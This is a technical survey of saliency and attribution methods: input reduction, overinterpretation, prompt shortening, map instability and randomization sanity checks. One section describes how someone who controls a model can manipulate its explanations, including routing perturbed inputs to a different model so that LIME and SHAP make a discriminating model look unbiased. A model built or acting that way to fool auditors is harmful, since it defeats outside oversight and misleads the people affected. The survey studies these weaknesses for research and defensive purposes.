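The networks trained on selected fragments came within about 0.2 percentage points in accuracy of those trained on full images. Four human participants did far worse on fragments of 100 test images, getting 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% when they saw 30% of the pixels and 68.2% when they saw half. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments carry valid statistical signals and that the original network's confidence isn't just a calibration error.

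### Whether the selection gives the answer away

This conclusion depends on how the pixels were chosen. Backward selection keeps the pixels that best support the class a trained network has already predicted. Suppose that the network decides a picture shows a ship and the search then keeps whatever looks most like a ship. A new network can learn to recognise the result of that choice, even if the same number of pixels chosen without the prediction would have told it much less. (The positions of the kept pixels can also give away the class, whatever their colours.)

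Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class, not the correct one, so that the correct label of a misclassified image could not leak into its fragment. But the prediction is right about 95% of the time, so a fragment that reveals the prediction nearly always reveals the correct label too.

Their own results suggest that this happened. To show that the signal was not specific to one model, they trained networks of one architecture on fragments selected by another. ResNet20 reached 92.52% accuracy when trained on full images, but 94.88% when trained on fragments that ResNet18 had selected by discarding 95% of every image. The simplest explanation is that the fragments contained some information about the predictions of ResNet18, which is the better classifier. In all six pairings, the new network's accuracy was within about 1.3 points of the selecting network's accuracy on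 its own fragments.

The random fragments avoid this problem because no model chose them. New networks still classified 51.27% of them correctly, about five times the rate of guessing. People correctly classified only 19.2% even of the selected fragments. A few dozen scattered pixels therefore contain information that a network can learn to use and that people mostly can't. The 51.27% is a safer measure of how much information they contain than the 94.96%.

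On ImageNet, the gap between selected and random pixels was much smaller. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained on the selected 10% of pixels, 64.5% when trained on a random 10%, and 77.2% when trained on full images. Random pixels therefore provided most of the useful information that the selected ones did. Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10, so it is less certain that people would find the ImageNet fragments meaningless.

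### Why the fragments fail on other trained networks

A new network can learn from the selected fragments, but other existing networks mostly can't classify them. One ResNet18 classified its own CIFAR-10 fragments with 94.8% accuracy. On the same fragments, a second ResNet18, trained on the same full images from a different random start, scored 25.8%, ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 scored 27.5%. Carter and colleagues had already found in 2019 that input subsets selected for one model were typically insufficient for another, both for beer reviews and for handwritten digits.

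These results are compatible with the success of retraining because the two experiments test different things. A picture with 95% of its pixels masked is out of distribution for a network trained on full images, and two such networks that agree on ordinary photographs can respond to it very differently. A network trained on fragments has seen thousands of them and has learned what separates the classes. Carter and colleagues take the poor transfer to mean that there are many different patterns a network could learn to rely on. We would also expect poor transfer if each network's confidence on fragments were partly an accident of its weights, which is closer to the view of Feng and colleagues.

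Retraining shows that a fragment contains information, but not that the original network used it. A network trained on random fragments reached 51.27% accuracy, while a network trained on full images scored 10.08% on them, which is no better than guessing. Carter and colleagues caution that a network trained on fragments may rely on different features from one trained on full images.

The two explanations are compatible, and each covers something the other leaves out. A real signal can explain why a network predicts "ship" from a handful of pixels, but it is less able to explain 99% confidence. If a typical set of 51 pixels supports a correct answer about half the time, a network with no information about how the pixels were chosen should have about 50% confidence in its answer. The high confidence is partly a result of the search, which looks for the fragments that produce the most confident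 predictions.

A tester can run the same checks on a text model by training one new model on reduced versions of all the training inputs and another, as a control, on random fragments of the same lengths. If the control beats guessing, short fragments contain real information about the label. If only the model trained on reduced inputs does, the selection itself may encode the label. Giving the reduced inputs to other trained models shows how much of the behaviour they share. The 81.3% agreement on SNLI, compared with 25.8% to 29.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, suggests that shared patterns in the data matter more for SNLI, although the two tasks have different numbers of classes and the SNLI models still saw the full premise.

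### Training models to be unsure

If the problem is that models never learn to be unsure, one can teach them. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the whole training set and then fine-tuned each model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)).

The first sum runs over the ordinary examples x and their labels y, and the second over the reduced examples x̃. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. With three labels, the entropy is 1.10 for an even split and 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two of reduced ones.

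| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed, so it had not depended on the models' confidence on fragments. Reduction now left more words, especially on SQuAD. The question about Tesla and Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did" with a confidence of 0.91, now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

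People also scored higher with most of the new fragments. Their score rose from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. On SNLI it rose by three to five points for entailment and contradiction but fell slightly for neutral examples, from 52.66 to 50.50. Some of the improvement may reflect the extra words. The comparison with randomly shortened inputs controls for length, and its results were mixed. The share of people who preferred the reduced question rose from 53.70% to 62.75% for SQuAD but barely changed for VQA (61.60% to 61.88%), and preferences for SNLI entailment remained nearly even at 50.62%.

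As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths. This neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer. Training on short inputs in general was therefore not enough, and the training had to use the particular fragments on which the models had kept their predictions.

For images, Carter and colleagues tried two remedies that don't require a search for fragments. One was an ensemble that averages the outputs of five separately trained ResNet18 networks. It was more accurate than a single network (96.07% versus 95.17%) and needed larger subsets of pixels to reach the same confidence. They suggest that each network relies on a different pattern, so a fragment has to contain several of these patterns at once.

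The other remedy, input dropout, masks a random 20% of the pixels in every image, both in training and in use. It also produced larger subsets. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.17% to 94.15% on ordinary test images but rose from 75.08% to 80.35% on images with added noise, blur and other damage. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of undamaged photographs collected in a similar way, accuracy fell from 88.89% to 86.28%. Input dropout seems to make the network better with damaged pictures, perhaps because it trains on them, but not with new pictures in general.

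Carter and colleagues treat a larger subset of pixels as a sign of less overinterpretation because people classify images better when they see more pixels. This evidence is indirect, since a model might need more pixels because it is less confident overall, and the people in their study didn't classify the ensemble's subsets.

### Scrambled sentences and pretrained models

Input reduction can make a sentence nonsensical by removing words, but reordering them can do the same. Gupta and colleagues sorted the words of MNLI hypotheses into alphabetical order. One hypothesis became "back certain distinctions imperative in looking is making on past the", and RoBERTa still labelled it as entailed with a probability of 0.97. Across the dataset, the model kept its prediction for 79% of the sorted hypotheses, with an average confidence of about 95%. When the researchers deleted the half of the words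 with the lowest gradient scores, it kept 69.4% of its predictions.

One study tested nine ways of scrambling or damaging the text. Crowd workers judged about 94% of the sentences whose words had been sorted to be meaningless, compared with 8% of the originals. When workers were asked to do the task on a mixture of all nine kinds of damaged text, they got 35% right, compared with 77% on intact text. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa were no more sensitive to the damage than the base versions, and kept slightly more of their predictions.

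Gupta and colleagues also ran the retraining experiment in reverse, training RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences and testing it on normal ones. On film-review sentiment it scored 91.97%, close to the 94.04% of a model trained on normal text, and on MNLI it reached about 97% of the normal model's accuracy. No model chose the word order, so the objection to the selected pixels doesn't apply, which makes this cleaner evidence of a real signal than the 94.96% on CIFAR-10. The result also undermines their definition of damaged inputs as containing no information about the label, because a model could hardly learn the task from sentences that contained none.

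A shuffled film review still contains words such as "thrilling", which may be all a sentiment classifier needs. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found that models of this family rely on such keywords in sentiment analysis and on matching words when comparing two texts. The researchers shuffled the words in one sentence of each correctly classified example. On five of six two-class tasks, between 75% and 90% of the predictions stayed the same, and average confidence fell by only about two percentage points.

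The exception was CoLA, where the task is to say whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The models correctly labelled most of the shuffled CoLA sentences unacceptable. Because half of the sentences had been acceptable before shuffling, accuracy against the original labels fell to 50.69%, about what guessing would give. The same kinds of model can therefore detect scrambled text when they are trained on a task that requires it. The other tasks did not require it, which is how Feng and colleagues explain overconfidence.

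Explicit training against nonsense works well on the kinds it covers. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label to the task and trained RoBERTa to use it for damaged text. On MNLI, the model rejected 97.10% of damaged inputs, while its accuracy on normal ones fell from 87.31% to 85.44%. Entropy training like that of Feng and colleagues, combined with a rule to reject any prediction below a set confidence, caught 89.22% of damaged inputs and left accuracy at 86.11%. The same rule without entropy training caught only 57.95%, even after temperature scaling. The test used the same nine kinds of damage as the training, though Gupta and colleagues report that training on one kind can also help with others.

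### Shorter prompts for large language models

Many recent studies shorten prompts for large language models, usually to save money or time. Their results can look like the 2018 finding, but if a person could still do the task with the shorter prompt, the deleted words were redundant and the model should not need them. The 2018 result is surprising because the model kept its prediction even though people could often no longer tell what the question was.

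Most of the newer work shows redundancy in the input. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) scores the words of a prompt by applying saliency methods to a small BERT model, then drops the lowest-ranked words. Cutting prompts by 20% preserved performance for most models on four tasks. Articles and auxiliary verbs typically add little, and human readers don't need many of them either.

*Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) had language models rewrite 60 long prompts as briefly as possible in ordinary language. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best method cut the prompts to 4% of their original length, or roughly five words for an average prompt of 128. The outputs scored 0.89 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. A short request in plain language isn't nonsense, though five words can hardly preserve every detail of a long one, and Juston and colleagues acknowledge that such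 measures can miss nuances.

The 65.3% cut reported by *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* also mostly reflects redundancy. The search shortened the worked examples in a prompt and left the new tasks intact. It tended to remove prose and keep the labels and logical expressions that showed the required format. But some of the shortest prompts worked mainly for the model that had produced them. Llama-3.3-70B cut its examples to about 29 tokens, and other models using that version reproduced less than half of the required content on average. With a version of about 90 tokens from the much smaller Gemma-2-9B, the average was 96.7%. The paper attributes the failures to shortcuts specific to one model. Pixel subsets similarly transfer poorly between image networks.

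Deleting words from a question lowers accuracy when the deletions aren't chosen to preserve the model's answer. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) deleted words by part of speech and tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest level removed function words such as articles and prepositions, and a stricter one left only nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as more words were deleted, in the worst cases to single digits. Most of the commercial models also wrote longer answers when the function words were missing. This doesn't contradict the 2018 finding, because deleting words by a fixed rule involves no search for the unusual fragments that preserve an answer. BERT also lost most of its SQuAD answers when words were deleted at random.

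*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports the closest recent result to a model keeping its prediction on nonsense. It found that pruning clear worked examples into apparent gibberish could improve a model's performance on various tasks. In several of them, the pruned prompts matched or beat those written by the best automatic methods. An evolutionary search chose what to delete based on how well the model then performed, so the remaining text was useful to the model even though it looked incoherent. But the gibberish was in the worked examples, which a model may need only to learn the format and the possible labels. Repeating the 2018 result on a current model would require searching for a shorter version of the question itself that keeps the model's answer the same, then testing whether people can still answer it.

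## Testing whether a map changes while the prediction stays the same

Input reduction rescores the words after every deletion, and the scores can change a lot. Feng and colleagues give an example from SQuAD in which the question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" and the answer is Death Wish Coffee. After the search deleted "contest", the leave-one-out map ranked "advertisement" as the most important remaining word and "QuickBooks" as the least important. The search then deleted "QuickBooks", and the model gave the same answer as before, but "advertisement" now ranked last.

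One test is to change the input slightly, confirm that the prediction stays the same, and compare the two maps. The test is easy to run but hard to interpret, because a map can change either because the method is unreliable or because the model processes the new input differently. It also differs from randomizing a model's weights to see whether the map changes, since a method that returned the same map for everything would pass the first test and fail the second.

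### First- and second-order sensitivity

Leave-one-out scores shift when words interact. Feng and colleagues don't give the model's confidence at each step of the QuickBooks example, so suppose it was 0.90 with both words present, 0.90 without "QuickBooks", 0.50 without "advertisement" and 0.90 without either. The score of "advertisement" is then 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 at first and 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 after "QuickBooks" has gone. In general, deleting word j lowers the score of word i by

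f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both),

which is 0.40 here. It would be zero for every pair of words in a model that simply added up a contribution from each word. Both maps in this example are correct, and the difference between them measures how strongly the two words interact.

Gradient maps have a similar formula. For a small change δ in the input, the Taylor expansion gives

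f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

for the model's output and

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

for the map. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry for features i and j is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. Feng and colleagues call the response of the output first-order sensitivity and the response of the map second-order sensitivity. The heatmap shifts while the prediction holds when the model has low first-order but high second-order sensitivity to the change.

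When all three features are zero, the function f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 30x₁x₃ has output 0 and gradient (1, 2, 0), so a gradient map ranks the second feature first. Raising x₃ to 0.1 leaves the output at 0 but changes the gradient to (4, 2, 0), so the first feature now ranks first. The third feature scores zero in both maps, although changing it reversed the order of the other two.

Deleting a whole word is a large step, so the expansion is only a rough guide for text. Feng and colleagues' broader point doesn't depend on the expansion. A heatmap makes it easy to think of the prediction as a weighted sum of words, which is misleading when the model combines words nonlinearly.

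### Small image changes that move the map

Feng and colleagues found the shifting heatmap without looking for it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to an image that would move its map as far as possible. They look for the δ that maximises

D(I(x), I(x + δ)),

where I is the map and D measures the difference between two maps. No pixel value may change by more than ε, and the predicted label must stay the same. The search takes up to 300 small steps in the direction that increases D. One version lowers the scores of the k pixels that ranked highest at the start, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third pushes importance into a chosen region. With the third, they moved the focus of the map for a picture of a truck to a cloud above it, and the network still recognised the truck.

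They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the pixels, and top-k overlap, which is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that remain in the top k. On 512 ImageNet photographs, the two searches whose results they could average changed the maps far more than random noise did. Maps from integrated gradients changed less than those from plain gradients or DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.

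Even random noise reordered the pixels. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 with any of the three methods. This overlap overstates the visible change because it counts a move to the neighbouring pixel as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The distance the centre of mass moved matched visible changes better. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) likewise proposes measures that take the location of pixels into account.

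Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match a target of their choice. They minimised

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x′ is the altered image, h its map, hᵗ the target map and g the network's whole output. The weight γ controls how strictly the output must stay put. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a photograph of a cat. They tried this on 100 images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients, and the classification never changed. The median change in the output was around 0.001, so this is a stricter result than one that holds only the label fixed.

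### Why the prediction can stay put

The map can change while the prediction stays the same because the two respond to different changes in the input. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the predicted class's score fastest, and they describe the two as orthogonal. Two directions picked at random in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are also nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. The result shows that the two directions are mostly unrelated, which is enough for an attacker to change the map without changing the prediction.

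Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that large inputs make maps more fragile. In the simplest nonlinear model, S = g(w·x), a change δ in the input changes each feature's gradient by a fraction (w·δ)g″/g′. If every input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, that sum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Maps of CIFAR-10 images were indeed harder to change. But in this model the fraction is the same for every feature, so the features' ranking stays the same, and any δ that changes the gradient also changes the prediction. The attacks need a network with several hidden units, whose contributions can change separately.

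Most image networks use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The output of such a network is made up of flat pieces joined at kinks. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the edge, so a tiny step across an edge can replace the map while hardly affecting the output. (The Hessian is zero inside each piece, so both groups of attackers substituted a smooth activation during the search and then tested the altered images on the original network.)

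### Adding a constant to every input

In the cases so far, the model may behave differently at the second input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ruled this out in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They add a constant m to the input and subtract w·m from the bias of each neuron in the first layer, where w is the neuron's weights. The two changes cancel, so every later calculation is the same.

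The original model might have one feature and compute f = 2x at x = 1. Adding 1 to the input and adjusting the bias to compensate gives f = 2x − 2 at x = 2.

| | f = 2x at x = 1 | f = 2x − 2 at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, replacement value 0 in both | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, replacement value 0, then 1 | 2 | 2 |

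Kindermans and colleagues say that a reliable method should give the same map in both cases, a requirement they call input invariance. Gradient times input fails because the input value has doubled while the gradient has stayed the same, so their product doubles.

Whether this is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Gradient times input estimates how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero, and zero means something different in the two models. An input of 0 to the second model corresponds to −1 in the first, where the output is −2. The output therefore falls by 4, from 2 to −2, so the doubled score is correct but measures a different change from the first model's score. The last row of the table shifts the replacement value along with the input, so that both scores measure the original change, and the scores agree.

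The same thing happened with real images. Kindermans and colleagues used handwritten digits, white on black, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other, so zero is black for the first network and white for the second. The gradient maps were identical, but gradient times input gives a pure white pixel a score of zero in the second network, however much the network relies on it. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the replacement value was black in both networks, but not when it was zero.

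They then used a shift that varied from pixel to pixel and contained a drawing of a cat. Gradient times input showed a cat as the explanation for a digit, and integrated gradients failed even with a uniform black image as the reference. Adding the drawing to the reference would have fixed integrated gradients, because the method uses only the difference between input and reference. But a user who didn't know about the shift would have no reason to do so. We would attribute the failure to the reference point, not to a mistake in the formula. It is still a practical problem, especially for text, where a zero embedding has no obvious meaning and nobody would notice a similar distortion.

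### Altered models with misleading maps

The constant shift changes a model's map without changing its predictions, and someone who controls the model can manipulate its explanations much more extensively. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two general approaches. The first adds a component that has large gradients at chosen words but doesn't affect the prediction, because it contributes equally to every label. The second targets explanation methods that delete or alter features. It detects inputs that look altered and sends them to a different model, while ordinary inputs still go to the original one. Sarpong and Commey describe how this second approach can hide discrimination. The model discriminates on real data, but LIME and SHAP, two methods that score features by running a model on many altered copies of an input, produce explanations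 that make it look unbiased.

In both cases the scores may be accurate in a narrow sense, since the gradient is the true slope of the combined model and the deletion scores are its true responses to deletions. But these scores don't show how the model treats the inputs it actually receives. An auditor who can only query a model therefore can't rely on a reassuring map, even if the model's accuracy is unchanged. Ju and colleagues respond that the attacks fail when users know the model's structure, and that people who want to understand a model usually have no reason to ignore its structure. This is a fair reply for developers examining their own models, but it doesn't help an outside auditor who can't see the structure.

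### Whether an unstable map is unfaithful

An unstable map can accurately describe an unstable function. In the model where either "good" or "great" is enough for an output of 1, deleting "great" leaves the output at 1 but raises the leave-one-out score of "good" from 0 to 1, because the prediction now depends on "good". With integrated gradients, the score of "good" rises from 0.5 to 1. If the leave-one-out map stayed the same, it would be wrong about one of the two reviews.

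Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient correctly captures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the one perturbed by their attack, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. Their results are therefore more a warning to people who use the maps, for example to choose where to take a biopsy, than evidence that the methods compute the maps incorrectly.

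Ju and colleagues tested whether a model can keep its label while changing the evidence it uses. They built a film-review classifier in two parts, one that picks about 20% of the words and another that sees only those words and predicts the sentiment. The chosen words show what the second part relied on, so no saliency method is needed. The researchers then replaced words with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection. By changing up to 10% of the words, they got a selection that shared no words with the original for 31.8% of reviews, counting synonyms as the same word. With up to 20% changed, the figure was 50.5%. The experiment shows that the same label is weak evidence of the same reasoning, and Ju and colleagues point out that with two labels, even random reasoning would agree half the time. An ordinary classifier has no selection step and may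 behave differently.

A stricter condition on the output might help. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests fail to separate weaknesses of the saliency method from those of the model. They propose comparing maps only for inputs that are close together and have similar logits (raw scores) for the predicted class. They trained a generator to produce such images. Their measure ranked saliency methods in the same order for well-trained and poorly trained models, while an earlier measure of sensitivity did not.

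This improves on checking only the label, but it doesn't solve the problem. The examples allow the logit to differ by up to 5, which could change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of almost 150 if the other logits stayed the same. Even an exact match wouldn't be enough, since the model of "good" and "great" outputs exactly 1 both before and after the deletion.

### How well the defences hold

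The most common defence is to smooth the map. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their maps. Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect by computing the map on a copy of the network with smoother activations, which takes one pass instead of the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically needs. They prove that smoother activations lower a bound on how far the gradient's direction can turn. Maps from both methods were much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed maps, even when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) also found that smoothed maps were more robust than plain gradients and integrated gradients on most measures.

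But a smoothed map describes the model's average behaviour around an input, or the behaviour of a smoother copy of the model, rather than exactly what the original model did to make its prediction. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without smoothing. For other models, they show that smoothing makes explanations more robust, though possibly less faithful to the model.

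Recent measurements are consistent with such a drawback. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested several methods on six ImageNet networks and proposed their own, ERIG, which spreads credit almost evenly over the pixels except where the gradient is large. The table gives their results for ResNet101. The insertion and deletion scores measure the model's confidence as the tests restore or remove pixels in order of importance.

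| Method | Largest change in map (lower is more stable) | Largest relative change (lower is more stable) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.6872 | 30.295 | 0.3951 | 0.3884 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.1391 | 102.340 | 0.1833 | 0.5138 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.066 | 0.4893 | 0.3270 |

On all six networks, SmoothGrad's largest change was smaller than that of integrated gradients, but SmoothGrad did worse on both insertion and deletion. Kiourti and colleagues similarly found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method they tested and the least faithful by their measure. ERIG did well on everything in the table, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

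The two stability columns give different results for SmoothGrad. The first measures the raw distance between two maps, so a method with tiny scores automatically does well. The second divides this distance by the size of the map and of the change in the input. ERIG is about 116 times as stable as the next-best method on the first measure but only about 12 times on the second. Raising ERIG's temperature setting makes its map more even. At the extreme, every pixel would get the same score, and the map would be very stable but useless. Myana and colleagues therefore choose an intermediate value and caution that stability alone does not guarantee faithfulness.

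Another approach is adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify images correctly even after the worst small change an attacker can find. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) found that models more resistant to such changes have gradient maps that look more like the input image. They proved this connection for linear models and found that it is looser for neural networks. A map that looks more like the image is more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to what the model does.

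Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made maps more stable when they added noise to the image, but worsened a measure that compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. A ratio like this can get worse because the logits move less, even if the map doesn't move more. Smoothing the network's internal features during adversarial training improved this measure somewhat. Accuracy on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, fell from 96.3% with normal training to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% when smoothing was added. Kamath and colleagues report that adversarially trained models have more robust maps on small datasets but that the advantage disappears on larger ones.

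These defences also offer few guarantees. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) points out that earlier training methods don't protect the map against every change of the permitted size. And retraining produces a different model, so a stable map of the new model doesn't show that the old model's map was right.

### Running a stability test

A tester first has to choose the changes. Myana and colleagues drew 50 random changes for each of 100 images, with no pixel value moving by more than 0.1, and recorded the largest change in the map. Their relative measure is the maximum over the altered inputs x′ of

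(‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖) ÷ (‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖),

where φ is the map. Random changes show what ordinary noise might do but can miss the worst case, which requires a search like that of Ghorbani and colleagues. For text, the tester can delete one low-ranked word at a time and compare the scores of the words that remain.

The tester needs to check both the prediction and the confidence for every altered input. Kiourti and colleagues found that for one image, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class in about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it in 85%. Copies whose predicted class changed don't belong in the comparison, but a report should state how many were discarded, since a high number is a sign that the model is unstable near that input.

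Using more than one measure of similarity helps. Rank correlation covers the whole map, including thousands of pixels that no reader will look at, while top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked pixels. Two unrelated rankings of 50,000 pixels would share about 2% of their top 1,000, so an overlap of 30% is low but well above chance. For images, the distance between the centres of the two maps shows whether the highlighted region has moved or only broken up differently.

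Some instability comes from the method. SmoothGrad and LIME use random samples, so they may give different maps for the same model and input. The tester can measure this variation by computing the map twice. Integrated gradients can be inaccurate if they use too few steps, in which case the scores no longer add up as completeness requires. Leave-one-out has neither problem when the model is deterministic, so if its map changes, the effects of the deletions have changed.

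If a shift remains after these checks, the next step is to measure the model's behaviour directly at both inputs. In the QuickBooks example, a tester would run the model on the question with both words, without "QuickBooks", without "advertisement", and without both. These four runs are enough to show whether "advertisement" stops mattering once "QuickBooks" is removed. If a map from another method shifts but the effects of deletion do not, that is some evidence against using the map to predict what deletion would do.

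## Testing whether a map stays the same while the model changes

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. They computed a map for one X-ray, replaced all of the network's weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned, and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so neither could show what the trained network had learned about bones.

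This failure is the opposite of the one Feng and colleagues reported in the same year, in which the heatmap changed although the model and its prediction did not.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

A randomization test compares a method's maps for a trained model with its maps for a model that has random weights or was trained on random labels.

1. Compute the trained model's maps for a set of inputs.
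2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Compute the maps again for the same inputs and measure how similar they are to the originals.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well and return to step 3, until no trained weights remain.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others, to see which layers a map depends on. They tested Inception v3, which they randomized in 17 blocks, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

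In the label version, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8. They then trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. The network could only do this by memorizing the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If its maps match those of a normally trained network, the maps can't explain how images relate to their labels. This version needs a full training run, and they used it only with the digits and the clothing.

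Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with four measures. Two are rank correlations, one computed on the signed scores and the other on their absolute values. If every score in a map changes sign, the signed correlation is −1 but the absolute one is still 1. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average, spread and pattern of scores in small windows. The fourth compares histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each map. All four equal 1 for identical maps. When real maps were compared with random noise, all four were within 0.005 of zero, so a high value indicates a resemblance.

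### Which maps changed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that both methods pass. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients, into one coarse heatmap. On Inception v3, however, its SSIM values clustered with those of the failing methods at the top of the range, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure.

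Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero each time it passes backward through a ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Neither method's map changed on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers were randomized. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of each digit as evidence for the prediction.

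Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the absolute correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity all stayed high. However, the signed correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps looked the same because the same pixels had large scores, but whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction was now random, which a map of absolute values doesn't show.

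### The input's own structure

Both of these methods multiply the input by something computed from the model. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the image still dominated the result. This was especially true when most of the image was black, because pixels with the value zero always score zero.

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised this point to defend integrated gradients, in reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's group. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black. With black as the replacement value, these pixels score exactly zero for every network, so they tie in both maps. If 80% of the pixels tie at zero and the rest are in random order, the rank correlation of the absolute scores is still about 0.98, so the test was guaranteed to produce a high correlation.

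When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the absolute correlation fell sharply and levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation doesn't show that the maps shared anything learned, because multiplying the same digits by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave an average of 0.424. The signed correlation fell to zero. This convincingly defends the numbers, but not the pictures made from them. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the way people display maps needs more work, and they say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

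Edges are a second source of structure. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A reader who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird, but an edge detector would highlight the same outline because it consists mostly of edges.

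A small untrained network can show how this happens. Its input is a row of six pixels with brightness 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, and its filter has the arbitrary weights 2 and −3. For each pair of neighboring pixels, the network computes twice the brightness of the first minus three times that of the second, and replaces negative results with zero. It then adds up the results. Only the pair across the edge gives a positive number, 2·3 − 3·1 = 3. The gradient is therefore 2 and −3 at those two pixels and zero everywhere else, so the map marks the edge.

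Adebayo and colleagues derive the two-dimensional version. With a 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform region all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient and only the edges stand out. But this can't fully explain why the guided methods fail, because the plain gradient also marks edges in this small network but changed greatly in the deep ones. Adebayo and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel suggesting that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

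### Whether the task decides the result

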